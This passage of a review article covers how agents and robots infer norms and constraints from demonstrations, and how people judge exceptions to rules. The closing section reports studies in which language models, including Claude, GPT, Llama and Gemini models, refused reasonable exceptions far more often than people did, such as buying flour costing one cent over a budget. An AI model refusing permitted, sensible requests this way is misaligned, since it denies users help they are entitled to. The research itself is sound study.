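| 150 | 57% | 43% | 4 |
| 225 | 79% | 34% | 8 |
| 300 | 83% | 32% | 9 |

In the second half of the run, the newcomer learned little more than one real norm, along with about five rules that were not real norms. When the experienced agents followed a single norm, only 6% of the rules the newcomer had adopted by the end were correct. Obeying nine extra rules might be acceptable for a cautious newcomer, but a robot that refused to move whenever the river was dirty would not be very useful.

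The comparison with millions of steps is also less impressive because the newcomer started with a great deal of information. Its list of 68 candidate rules included all five norms, with the right roles and thresholds. Its prior of 0.05 for each rule implied 3.4 norms, which is not far from five. It also had a reasonably accurate model of its world and could see every action of all three experienced agents, 900 in 300 steps. A model-free learner has to discover how to act as well as which acts to avoid, whereas the newcomer could plan, though Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that planning takes more computation.

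The newcomer also knew what the agents wanted, so it avoided the problem faced by Tan and Ong's cafeteria visitor, who can't be sure whether the customer likes returning trays. If the farmer disliked apples and the newcomer assumed otherwise, seeing the farmer ignore ten apples would convince it of a norm that didn't exist. Watching more people helps if their tastes differ, but not if the whole community dislikes apples.

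Even so, the experiment shows that a learner can infer a rule from compliance alone if it can work out what people would have done without the rule. Li and colleagues found that language models in a similar position barely improve from observing compliance.

### Where the inferences went wrong

The newcomer had trouble learning the farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples. After 300 steps, its average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. Farmers had to chase their assigned cleaner to pay, and often failed. Oldenburg and Tan report that the newcomer often concluded that the duty didn't exist, when it was only hard to fulfil. A person might have concluded that the duty did exist, because a farmer who owes nothing has no reason to go out of their way to chase a cleaner with an apple. A better learner would give the attempt more weight than the missed payment.

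The newcomer also made the opposite error, inferring prohibitions that agents obeyed only by accident. It sometimes learned, for example, that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is polluted. The river rarely got that dirty because agents kept cleaning it, so they rarely had a chance to break this rule. The newcomer took the lack of violations as support for the prohibition.

Small amounts of evidence can add up to such a conclusion. If each observed action multiplied the odds of a false rule by only 1.01, about 590 actions would raise its probability from 0.05 to 0.95. The experienced agents supplied 900. This should seldom happen with an accurate model of their behaviour, because someone would eventually break the supposed rule, and that would count heavily against it. But the newcomer assessed each rule as if no other norm were in force, so it could mistake the effects of the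 duty to clean for evidence of a prohibition on moving.

Updating each rule separately also causes trouble when several rules fit the same behaviour. Suppose agents leave ten apples alone on other people's land. Three rules on the list would explain this: "no taking apples", "no entering other people's land" and "no taking apples from other people's land". With separate updates, as in the calculation above, all three reach a probability of 0.96, so the newcomer adopts all of them. A learner that considered all eight combinations of the three rules, with the same priors and additive penalties, would give each rule a probability of only about 0.60 and would not adopt any of them yet.

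More varied observations could then separate the rules. An agent eating an apple at home is evidence against the ban on all apples, and an agent crossing a neighbour's empty field is evidence against the ban on entering. The newcomer's separate updates also respond to these cases, but they don't reduce the support for one rule when another already explains the same behaviour, a step statisticians call "explaining away".

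But some of the extra rules were harmless. A cleaner who cleans the river whenever it is more than 30% polluted also follows the versions of that rule with thresholds of 35%, 40% and so on up to 60%. Each of these six versions counts as a separate mistake if the newcomer adopts it. The low share of correct rules therefore overstates how badly the newcomer misjudged the norms, though it isn't clear by how much.

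### When learners watch other learners

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan simulated a society of six agents, two in each role, and replaced each agent at the end of its life with a new one that had to learn the norms from scratch. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600.

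The difference came partly from how many agents each norm applied to. Everyone kept the prohibition, so a new agent could learn it from five others, while a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. The agents in this experiment also chose again every ten steps which norms to follow, so they sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through, giving others even less to observe. A norm that binds only a few people may therefore need a longer apprenticeship, or explicit teaching, to survive.

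Oldenburg and Tan also put three learners together without any experienced agents. The learners started with low confidence in every norm, tried some out, and learned from each other's behaviour until they agreed on a shared set. Many of these norms had no apparent function. One was a ban on moving while facing east, which seems to have emerged in 6 of the 13 runs (the paper gives 0.46%, probably meaning 0.46).

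Someone who gives up an apple probably believes in a norm, but may be wrong about it. If another learner takes this as evidence of the norm and gives up an apple too, the first learner gains evidence that its own belief helped to create. Once everyone complies, the norm exists in Oldenburg and Tan's sense, so the learners end up right. A newcomer to an established community can't count on ending up right, especially if the people it watches are also newcomers.

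### Constraints inferred from a single demonstrator

Robotics researchers had already worked on a version of this problem in which the demonstrations come from one agent rather than a community. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows what the demonstrator wants, such as a short route, but doesn't know which places or actions are off limits. Their method looks for the constraint that makes the observed routes most probable. If R is the reward for a route, the probability of taking it under a set of constraints C is

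P(route | C) = e^R / Z(C)

for any route that C allows, and 0 for the others. Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all allowed routes. A constraint that removes attractive routes makes Z(C) smaller, which raises the probability of every route that remains.

Suppose someone crossing a park would, without any rules, cut across the lawn 80% of the time, take the gravel path 19% of the time and climb a wall 1% of the time. The learner sees ten walks, all on the gravel path. If the lawn is banned, each walk is five times as probable as it would be without rules, so all ten together are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, times as probable. If only the wall is banned, the ten walks together are about 1.1 times as probable. This is the size principle again, except that each excluded route counts according to how attractive it was, so avoiding the lawn is much stronger evidence of a ban than avoiding the wall.

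The method also has the size principle's main problem. Once the lawn is off limits, banning the wall would make the ten walks about 1.7 times as probable, so the method favours banning that too. If any set of constraints were allowed, the best-fitting set would forbid everything the demonstrator never did. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one simple constraint at a time and stop when the next would hardly improve the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes the alternative of penalising large sets of constraints.

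Scobee and Sastry tested their method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. Earlier walks through the empty space had shown which routes people preferred. The method found the obstacle but also marked three squares outside it as off limits. In a simulated grid, false constraints became rarer as the number of demonstrations grew.

The method has two further limits for learning norms. It needs demonstrations without violations, because a single walk across the lawn rules out a ban on crossing it. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer would only become less confident that the ban exists. The method also doesn't distinguish between what an agent may not do and what it cannot do. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit, which is a norm, and accelerates slowly because of its engine, which is a physical constraint. The method treats both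 as the same kind of constraint.

### Recent work on inferring constraints

A learner with only one demonstrator can't easily tell a constraint from a dislike. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so most methods assume the reward is known. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and uses several demonstrators, much as Tan and Ong's account of norms suggests. Its learner was given 20 routes through a small grid, ten by agents who preferred grass and ten by agents who preferred rocks, without being told which were which. It tried to infer both sets of preferences and the squares that were off limits to everyone.

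The method identified the forbidden water squares, but it also marked as forbidden some ordinary squares that no agent happened to visit. On a grid of 25 squares, its average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a method that builds on Scobee and Sastry's. If each square counts as either allowed or forbidden, these errors equal less than one wrong square and about six. However, separating the two kinds of agent contributed little to this accuracy. When Shah and colleagues made their method treat all 20 routes as coming from one kind of agent, the error was 0.027, compared with 0.023 for the full method in the same test. The difference was much smaller than the variation between runs.

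*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) states the inference from forgone gains most explicitly. The paper proves that if a demonstrator always chooses the best permitted route, any route with a higher reward must break a constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. The learning algorithm generates small changes to the demonstrated actions, predicts the results, and treats the changes that would have earned a higher reward as probable violations. This gives it examples of forbidden behaviour without anyone having to break a rule.

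In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the inferred forbidden areas matched the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method averaged 0.71, while an earlier method that was also given some behaviour that may have broken the rules averaged 0.43. But their proof requires a perfect demonstrator, and they do not expect its conditions to hold exactly in practice. A walker who never noticed the shortcut across the lawn would leave the same evidence as one who knew it was forbidden. The main method also assumes that the reward is known, as Scobee and Sastry's does.

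Even perfect demonstrations may not reveal the actual rule. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) considers a driver who must not hit a tree. A careful driver also avoids every combination of position and speed that would make a crash inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove that a driver trying to avoid only the tree would behave the same as one trying to avoid all these situations, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish the two constraints. They show that the standard methods learn the wider one.

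This causes problems when the learner has a different vehicle. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, and a lorry that brakes half as hard needs 20. If neither can swerve, a constraint learned from the car would let the lorry get too close to the tree, and one learned from the lorry would keep the car farther back than necessary. The error is similar to the newcomer's ban on moving beside a dirty river, because in both cases competent agents avoid a situation that no rule forbids.

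More demonstrations from the same car would not fix this, but a learner can reduce other uncertainties by choosing which demonstrations to request. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the learner picks start and end points that should produce informative routes. In the park, it could ask someone to walk between two benches on opposite sides of the lawn. If both benches stood beside the gravel path instead, a walk along the path would not be evidence of a ban.

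## Demonstrations of correct conduct only: a supermarket and a pedestrian crossing

A learner that doesn't know what people want can't easily infer a ban from the shortcuts they don't take. It may instead apply a default to acts it has never seen, either treating them as forbidden or judging them by how much they resemble acts it has seen. Experiments with simulated shoppers and drivers, none of whom broke a norm while the learner watched, show where each default goes wrong.

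### Treating what shoppers do as a duty

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little describe a learner that watches others in a simulated supermarket before it shops there itself. It interprets their behaviour as cautiously as possible. If it has seen only one act in a state such as standing at the entrance, it treats that act as obligatory there. If it has seen several different acts there, it treats each as permitted. It treats all other acts as forbidden unless an instruction or other evidence indicates otherwise.

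Suppose the first shopper turns left at the entrance. The learner infers that turning left is obligatory, and a second shopper who turns left changes nothing. When a third walks straight ahead, the learner treats both acts as permitted and turning right as still forbidden. Later shoppers can add more permitted acts, but no observation can turn a permission back into a duty. The learner therefore becomes more lenient as it sees more varied behavior, even if it never sees a violation.

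Scheutz and Little warn that the resulting duties may not be real norms, because an "obligatory" act may just be the best move available and a "forbidden" one may only be inefficient. This was common in their first experiment, in which shoppers walked to the baskets. The demonstrations came from a program that had learned the task by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). It gained 1,000 points for reaching the baskets, and lost 1 point per step and 50 for each norm violation. After 2,500 practice runs, it supplied 1,000 demonstrations.

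The store is a grid of 437 squares, 88 of which are inaccessible or next to the baskets. On 278 of the other 349 squares, or 80%, the learner concluded that exactly one act was obligatory. But the simulation checks for only twelve norms, including bans on shoplifting, running into people and blocking the exit, and none of them governs which way shoppers walk from an open square. The learner must therefore have mistaken the walking habits of the program that gave the demonstrations for duties on most of the 278 squares. A thousand demonstrations by the same program are little better evidence of a norm than a few, just as three tray returns by one customer were no better evidence than a single return.

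### How much the caution helped

After watching the demonstrations, the learner practised the task by reinforcement learning, choosing only among acts it had inferred were permitted. It reached the baskets nearly every time from the start. A program that practised without these restrictions did well only after about 1,500 runs. Scheutz and Little also tried inverse reinforcement learning, which recovered rewards similar to the real ones but took about 50 hours.

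The comparison with unrestricted practice favors learning from demonstrations, because following any demonstrated path already solves the task. The demonstrator also had to be trained for 2,500 runs first. A fairer comparison would be with a program that imitates the demonstrations, which Scheutz and Little leave to future work. So the results show that demonstrations save a lot of practice, but not that sorting acts into duties and permissions saves more than imitation would.

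The restrictions were also supposed to prevent violations. An ordinary reinforcement learner working through a shopping list could commit more than 50 violations per run early in training. The cautious learner should commit none, because it tries only actions that a norm-following shopper performed in the same state.

This argument works only if the description of the state includes everything the norms depend on. In the basket task, it included only the shopper's position, so the "obligatory" step would cause a collision if someone else stood on the next square. Some norms also depend on what happened earlier, such as the ban on standing near the exit for too long. Suppose one shopper steps east from a square near the exit, and another steps west onto that square. A learner that combined the two moves could walk back and forth until it was blocking the exit, although norm-following shoppers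 had demonstrated every step.

### Comparing two routes

A duty to walk north from a particular square is useless in a store with a different layout. Scheutz and Little therefore added a second procedure that compares whole routes. It finds the places that all the routes share and checks which facts about the shopper changed between one shared place and the next. If a fact became true, the learner infers a duty to make it true at some point, by any means.

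Take two short routes:

- entrance, fish counter, basket stand, main aisle, chicken shelf, checkout, exit
- entrance, bread shelf, basket stand, main aisle, lettuce shelf, checkout, exit

The learner ignores the fish counter and the three shelves, because only one shopper visited each. At the shared places, these facts hold for both shoppers when they arrive:

| Shared place | Has a basket | Has food in the basket | Has paid |
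|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | no | no | no |
| Basket stand | no | no | no |
| Main aisle | yes | no | no |
| Checkout | yes | yes | no |
| Exit | yes | yes | yes |

Nothing changes between the entrance and the basket stand, so the learner infers no duty there. By the main aisle, both shoppers have a basket, so the learner infers the duty "at some point, have a basket". The next row adds "have food in the basket", and the row after that adds "have paid". One shopper has chicken and the other has lettuce, so the learner infers no duty to have either food.

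Scheutz and Little applied the procedure to two simulated shopping trips, one for chicken and one for lettuce. It produced four duties: get a basket, put something in it, pay, and go to the exit. These duties are a large improvement on the 278 instructions about squares because they would make sense in any supermarket.

The two shoppers' lists have to differ, however. If both had bought chicken, the learner would have inferred that shoppers must buy chicken. Longer lists could easily overlap in this way. The store sells 27 foods, so two shoppers with five random items each have a 67% chance of sharing at least one. With three shoppers, the chance that all three lists share a food falls to about 16%, so more demonstrations help, provided the lists vary.

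Even when their lists vary, all the shoppers behave alike in some ways for reasons unrelated to norms. Scheutz and Little's simulated shopper followed a plan that sent it to the baskets, the shelves, the checkout and the exit, finishing each stage before starting the next. The four learned duties are essentially these stages. Paying corresponds to one of the twelve norms, the ban on leaving with unpaid food, and going to the exit is related to another, the ban on leaving through the entrance. But no norm requires anyone to take a basket or buy anything. A customer who looked around and left with nothing would break three of the four duties without doing anything wrong.

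If the demonstrations included such a customer, who enters and leaves without getting a basket, food or a receipt, the comparison would drop the duty to pay along with the duty to have a basket. The correct rule is conditional ("if you have food, pay before you leave"), but the procedure keeps only what every customer does, so it can't identify a duty that applies only to some of them.

It also can't find most prohibitions. A shopper who avoids running into people brings about no new fact, so the table would look the same if collisions were allowed. The square-by-square duties exclude collisions with shelves, because no demonstrator walked into one, but they also exclude many harmless acts.

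### What the supermarket learner takes for granted

Scheutz and Little assume that every act has its intended result. In a less predictable store, someone might bump the robot onto a square that no demonstrator had visited. Every act there would count as forbidden, including returning to its previous square. Scheutz and Little suggest that the robot could try different acts until it reached a familiar square, or use its more general duties to decide where to go next.

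They also assume that all the demonstrators follow the same norms. A single shoplifter among a thousand honest shoppers would be enough for leaving without paying to count as permitted, and no number of honest shoppers could reverse this.

Finally, the simulation supplies the facts that the learner compares, such as whether a shopper has a basket. If it didn't supply "has paid", the learner would find only that everyone passes the checkout. Scheutz and Little mention that a learner could acquire such descriptions from observation, but their experiments don't test this.

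### A light that predicts everything

*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) simulates cars at a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. A car at the stop line may always wait, but it may enter only if the light is green, no pedestrian is closer than 3 metres, and there is no emergency vehicle. It must not stop on the crossing. The learner is not given these rules, but it observes about 1,570 steps from 300 drivers who obey them.

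In these demonstrations, pedestrians cross only on red, and drivers never hesitate on green. The learner therefore never sees a green light with a pedestrian closer than 3 metres. "Enter on green unless there is an emergency vehicle" fits every observed step as well as the real norm does. Even a careful Bayesian learner could not have told the two apart, because the pedestrians' behaviour kept the decisive case from occurring.

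Sulc trained a neural network on the demonstrations to estimate how permissible each move is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network then scored the moves of 2,000 new drivers, half of whom broke the norm, and flagged any move below 0.5. Pedestrians sometimes stood on or near the crossing when the light was green, but the network flagged none of the cars that entered on green while a pedestrian was on the crossing.

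In the demonstrations, drivers waited when a pedestrian was close, but the light was always red at the time. The red light alone was enough to predict that they would wait, so training did little to make the network give the pedestrian any weight of its own. Sulc's explanation is that the green light dominates. The network correctly learned that the light is a core feature of the norm, but this kept it from learning that the pedestrian is one too.

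A surface feature can hide a core feature in the same way. In an experiment in *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book was lying on top. The demonstrations showed both movements equally often, but each usually appeared with a particular background colour. With a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. It succeeded in 44% of the tests.

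Unlike the drivers' demonstrations, the robot's included some cases in which the colour did not predict the correct movement, but too few. A learner that eliminates candidate rules needs only one such case, whereas a network that fits the overall pattern may need many. The researchers traced the failures to the demonstrations that had contributed most to them, mainly horizontal pulls in front of white backgrounds. After they removed half of the demonstrations, which left a more balanced set, the success rate rose to 84%. Each success rate comes from only 25 tests, but the difference is large. Another limitation is that the method can find the cause only after the robot has failed.

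The misleading feature can even be a result of the behaviour the learner is trying to explain. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a standard example in which a program learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. The brake indicator is usually lit while a driver keeps braking, so the program may learn to brake because the indicator is on. In fact, the driver brakes because of a hazard on the road, and braking turns the indicator on.

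### Adding a written rule

The crossing learner could also receive one written rule, "never be on the crosswalk with a pedestrian on it". The rule is correct but incomplete, since the real norm also protects pedestrians 1 or 2 metres away. Sulc tried the rule as a filter that blocked forbidden moves after the network was trained and, separately, as part of the training, together with a requirement that at least one move be permitted in every situation.

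The training program applied both to all 216 situations it covered in which a car could still move, including about 81 that never occurred in the demonstrations. This allowed the rule to affect cases that no driver had shown. Leaving aside some smoothing, the program tried to reduce two costs whenever a pedestrian was on the crossing:

cost of the rule = permission to enter

cost of the requirement = 1 − the larger of (permission to enter, permission to wait)

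Suppose the network starts with a permission of 0.9 for entering and 0.1 for waiting. The rule adds 0.9 to the loss, so training pushes the permission to enter towards 0. The requirement would then add 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and training can reduce this only by raising the permission to wait. So the network learns that a car may wait on green for a pedestrian, although no driver has ever done so.

The two loss terms can also work against each other. While entering still has the higher value, the easiest way to satisfy the requirement is to increase the permission for entering. In three of five runs, adding the requirement in this simple form made the network permit the forbidden move again. Sulc solved this by setting the permission for that move to zero, so only waiting could satisfy the requirement.

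The table compares these versions with a lookup table, which permits exactly the moves shown in the demonstrations. This rule is close to the supermarket learner's cautious default. The figures are averages over five runs.

| What the learner used | Entering with a pedestrian on the crossing, flagged | Entering with a pedestrian 1–2 m away, flagged | Correct waits, wrongly flagged | Law-abiding drivers, wrongly flagged |
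|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Network, demonstrations only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Network, rule as a filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Network, rule and requirement in training | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

The lookup table caught every violation in the first two columns, but only because it forbade every move it did not contain, which left about 81 situations with no permitted move. The network trained only on demonstrations let cars drive at pedestrians on green and flagged cars that correctly waited for them. Sulc's training treated a move as forbidden if no driver chose it in a situation that did occur, so the network learned that drivers should not wait on green.

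Using the rule as a filter stopped the most dangerous error but left the car with no permitted move in three of the 216 situations, presumably one for each type of vehicle in training. In those three, the filter forbade entering and the network still forbade waiting. The requirement that some move be permitted resolved these cases because a car at the stop line has only two moves, so ruling out one leaves the other. In the supermarket, a shopper can do many things in each state, so the same requirement would not identify which of them is permitted.

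Training with the rule also lowered the permission to enter when a pedestrian was 1 metre away, to about 0.5, because the network treats similar situations alike. As a result, it flagged 29% of the violations at 1–2 metres, though this varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 21 percentage points). The network had no evidence that the norm extended beyond the crossing itself. It would probably have made the same adjustment if the written rule had been complete, and the adjustment would then have been a mistake.

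An overall score can hide these differences. Sulc also measured how often the model rated a violating driver as more suspicious than a law-abiding one. The network trained only on demonstrations did so 90% of the time, and adding the rule and the requirement raised this only to 95%. The first network missed every car that entered on green with a pedestrian on the crossing but still scored well, presumably because most violations in the test were of kinds it could detect, such as entering on red.

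### Why the cautious default did better in the supermarket

The supermarket learner used its norms to choose its own actions. It could follow a demonstrated route to the baskets, so it lost little by believing that thousands of other acts were forbidden. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes an earlier method for finding prohibitions when everyone complies. It points out that some of the method's false prohibitions also don't matter in practice, because they concern states that a compliant agent could never reach.

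At the crossing, Sulc's models had to judge other drivers, who sometimes did things the models had not seen. Any unnecessary prohibition a model had learned could therefore lead it to accuse a driver falsely, and the lookup table accused four out of five law-abiding drivers. The supermarket learner would probably do about as badly if it had to judge other shoppers. Even in guiding its own behaviour, its caution worked well only as long as nothing pushed it off a demonstrated route.

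A learner can also forbid some of what it hasn't seen and permit the rest. Shah and colleagues' method forbids an unvisited place only if the prohibition clearly helps to explain the demonstrators' routes, and Zhang and colleagues' method relies on gains that demonstrators passed up. Neither method would reveal the pedestrian rule from Sulc's demonstrations, because no driver in them gave up a chance to enter on green.

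### Which errors more demonstrations can correct

More demonstrations of correct behaviour can show a learner that its rule is too narrow, but not that it is too wide. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give a simple example. A language contains either all strings of letters or only those of even length, and the learner sees strings from it one at a time. The learner can guess "even length only" until a string of odd length appears, then switch to "all strings". This eventually gives the right answer in both cases, although no number of even strings proves that an odd one won't follow. A learner that started with "all strings" would never see anything to contradict that guess, even if it was wrong.

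The learner has the same problem if it treats acts as strings and permitted acts as the language. One shopper who walks straight ahead can refute a narrow guess such as "Turning left is obligatory", but a million more drivers entering on green with no pedestrian nearby would all fit a wide guess such as "Cars may enter on green". This is a good reason to start with the cautious default, at least when being too strict for a while does little harm.

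How long a learner stays too strict depends on how often people use their permissions. If one shopper in ten takes a permitted alternative, the learner has to watch 29 different shoppers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If nobody wants to take it, the learner will keep treating it as forbidden. At Sulc's crossing, drivers were allowed to wait on green even when every pedestrian was far away, but none did, and none of the models learned that this was allowed.

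More generally, *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most collections of possible languages, a large class of language models can't learn from valid examples alone to produce every valid new string without also producing invalid ones. A learner that also gets labelled examples of invalid strings can do this for any countable collection. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) studies how much of the valid range a learner can still guarantee without such labels. These theorems concern infinite languages and a learner's behaviour in the long run, so they don't predict how badly a learner will do at a crossing with 216 situations. But they suggest that Sulc's network needed a different kind of information rather than more examples of correct conduct.

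A learner whose norm is too strict needs to find out that something it rules out is permitted. It can learn this from more varied demonstrations, from a requirement like Sulc's, or by asking someone questions, as Ayub and Wagner's robot does. Adults given a list of prohibitions often assume that everything else is permitted. The supermarket learner could not safely assume this, because nobody had given it any prohibitions.

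A written rule, or a sanction against someone who breaks it, can correct a norm that is too permissive by showing what is prohibited. A demonstration can do this only if it comes from the right situation. One driver who stopped on green for a pedestrian would be better evidence than all 300 drivers in the experiment, because the light gave that driver no reason to stop. An experimenter could arrange such a case, as *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* does when it chooses where its demonstrators start and finish, but would first have to suspect that pedestrians matter.

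The person who wrote the crossing rule already knew this, so the learner didn't discover the missing feature. It also couldn't check the rule. Sulc points out that training fits whatever rules it receives, without signaling when one is wrong or incomplete. A rule against entering when a cyclist is behind the car would have changed the network's judgments just as readily.

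## Jumping the queue: exceptions and the purpose of a rule

The written rule at Sulc's crossing protected pedestrians on the crossing but not those a metre or two away. Anyone who knew what the rule was for would have protected both. A rule's purpose can also show when not to apply it. "Wait your turn" comes without a list of exceptions, yet most people would let a cleaner skip the line for a toilet, even if they had never seen it happen.

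### Twenty-five reasons to skip a line

In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge such cases. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a queue at a deli with a single cashier, outside a single-person toilet, or at airport security. They then read about people who wanted to go ahead for various reasons, and said whether each could.

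Awad and colleagues coded each of the 25 reasons by whether the person wanted the main service (a purchase, the toilet or the security check) and whether they had already waited once.

| | Has already waited | Has not waited |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the main service | 2 cases, such as buying another soda with lunch | 12 cases, such as ordering a sandwich |
| Wants something else | 4 cases, such as replacing a dropped spoon | 7 cases, such as repairing the deli's oven |

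Approval varied a lot within both rows, so the answers did not fit a simple rule that people who want something else may go ahead and everyone else must wait. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which draws on a related set of queue cases, includes two examples of people who want the main service and have not waited. Of 86 respondents, 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without waiting. Only 5% would let someone go to the front because their flight leaves in three hours.

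Participants also rated how much better or worse off the cutter and the people in line would be, and said what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in line. Their answers about everyone cutting tracked the judgments most closely. Awad and colleagues call this way of thinking universalization.

A small calculation shows why it can separate cases that look alike. Suppose you wait ten minutes at the deli. A customer who skips the line to buy a soda delays you by a minute, and so does the diabetic customer. But if everyone in their situation did the same:

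extra wait = number of people who would cut while you wait × time each one takes

You lose three minutes if three people cut in for another soda during your wait, but 0.3 seconds on average if someone cuts in once in every 200 waits because they urgently need sugar.

The calculation doesn't explain every case. In an earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) suggest that a customer may usually skip the line for tap water but not for another soda, even if both take equally long. This seems to be because the line exists to give customers turns to buy things, and getting tap water isn't a purchase.

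How much the cutter gained had no detectable effect on the judgments, and Awad and colleagues conclude that participants considered only how much others lost. This result is hard to interpret, because the diabetic customer differs from an ordinary one mainly in need. Some participants thought that cutters gained little even when they got their way, so the question about gain may not have measured need well. Need could also have influenced the answers about everyone in the same situation.

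The model that Awad and colleagues fitted to the data leaves out whether the person had already waited. This doesn't show that waiting is irrelevant, because the model treats each of the 25 reasons separately, and the reason already determines whether the person had waited.

It is also unclear whether people's thoughts about consequences produced their judgments. Someone who has decided that cutting is fine may rate its effects as mild for that reason. Half the participants rated the consequences first and half judged first, and the order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that people consider the consequences without being asked. But the order would also make no difference if people judged by intuition and chose ratings to match. With about 100 people per queue, the comparison could have detected only fairly large effects.

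### A purpose instead of a list of exceptions

Awad and colleagues doubt that people have memorised the exceptions to queueing, because people's judgments are fairly consistent even in situations they have never encountered. In *Flexibility in moral cognition*, for example, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine collected judgments about a video game in which characters sometimes have to line up for water.

Jin and colleagues describe an alternative that draws on the philosophical idea that moral decisions should depend on what the people affected could agree to. On this account, people know a rule's function as well as its wording. A queue, for instance, might exist to distribute something in an orderly way while giving everyone's claim equal weight. To judge a new case, people consider what the rule is for, whether breaking it would be compatible with that function, and what else is at stake. A customer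 who waited and then received the wrong order is allowed to go straight back to the counter, because otherwise their claim would count for less than everyone else's.

A rule's purpose can settle at least some cases that nobody thought of when listing its exceptions. It can also make the rule wider, while exceptions can only make it narrower. Awad and colleagues give the example of a park that bans vehicles to keep visitors safe and undisturbed. Given this purpose, wheelchairs and ambulances are allowed, but there is also a reason to keep out drones, which aren't exactly vehicles.

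The clearest test used a rule that participants could not have known. Jin and colleagues described a summer camp that bans "cannonballing" into the pool. In some versions the splashes would ruin the children's art, and in others the noise would distract the children while they made it. The study asked 149 people to judge 28 cases. When the rule was meant to protect the art, only 32% would allow a jump by a girl so small that she makes no loud noise but still makes a big splash. If the rule were meant to prevent noise, her jump would be harmless. A general list of excuses would not cover this case, so a learner needs to know the rule's purpose to judge it.

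Other cases are weaker evidence, because a short list of broad exceptions would also cover them. When the rule was about noise, 70% of participants would let a child jump in to escape a bee, but an exception for emergencies explains that equally well. Exceptions for emergencies, quick requests and people who work there would cover many of the 25 queue cases, and Awad and colleagues rejected only a much simpler rule. Their model predicted participants' answers better than most standard machine-learning methods did. But it used each participant's own ratings, and the researchers seem to have tested it on further answers about the same 25 reasons, so the result doesn't show that the model could handle a new reason.

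High stakes can also outweigh a rule's purpose. In another set of cases, a stranger asks a man called Hank to damage his neighbour's property. Of 60 people, 3% thought Hank could break all the neighbour's windows for $100, but 87% thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if the stranger would otherwise kill his son. The rule against damaging property protects the neighbour's interests just as much in both cases.

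The participants in the pool study also read what the rule was for, so the study shows that people can use a rule's purpose when they are told it. A newcomer who has seen only a few incidents would first have to work out the purpose.

### How language models handled exceptions

Jin and colleagues gave language models 148 cases about queues, property and a swimming pool. Most people would allow breaking the rule in 58 of them, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 61% of the time. InstructGPT, one of the strongest models in 2022, scored 64%, and nearly all its errors were "no" answers in cases where most people would allow an exception. When the researchers asked it beforehand about the rule's purpose and the harms and benefits of breaking it, its accuracy rose only to 66%, but it recognised more of the permitted cases, and wrong "no" answers fell to 67% of its errors.

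InstructGPT seemed to have particular trouble with the purpose of a rule. When asked whether an act fitted that purpose, it was right 40% of the time, against 37% for random guessing. 79% of its explanations quoted the literal rule without mentioning the new circumstances. Some explanations ruled out cannonballing even on a day without an art class.

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) found that much newer models were also too strict. The study gave 303 people and 13 models ten policies, each with six degrees of violation. One policy allowed customers to return shirts only in their original condition, but 73% of the people would accept the return of a shirt that had arrived torn. In another case, a friend needed flour for a birthday cake and had set a limit of $10. The flour cost $10.01, and 92% of the people would buy it. The models usually refused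 in both cases.

People also considered the size of the violation. About 60% would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside a shop's delivery area, but 91% would refuse one 15 miles outside. The models mostly refused whatever the size. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did in all 60 combinations of policy and violation. Claude, Llama and Gemini models did so in 58, 55 and 48 combinations, respectively. Asking models to reason by an ethical theory barely helped, because they found arguments for refusing within each theory. One model used virtue ethics to argue that spending the extra cent would be a small lapse of integrity.

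The size of the gap depends partly on how DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues measured it. People disagree, whereas a model tends to repeat the same answer, especially at the settings used for most of these models. A model that always approved the delivery 0.01 miles outside the area would agree with the majority but still differ from people's approval rate by 40 percentage points. This can't explain the gap in the flour case, where the models refused to do what nearly everyone would do. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

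In other studies, models do seem to recognise purposes. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that both the wording and the purpose of a rule affected models' judgments about whether someone had broken it, much as they affect people's. The result held when the researchers changed the instructions and the rating scale, but on one set of stories the models relied on the wording more than expected.

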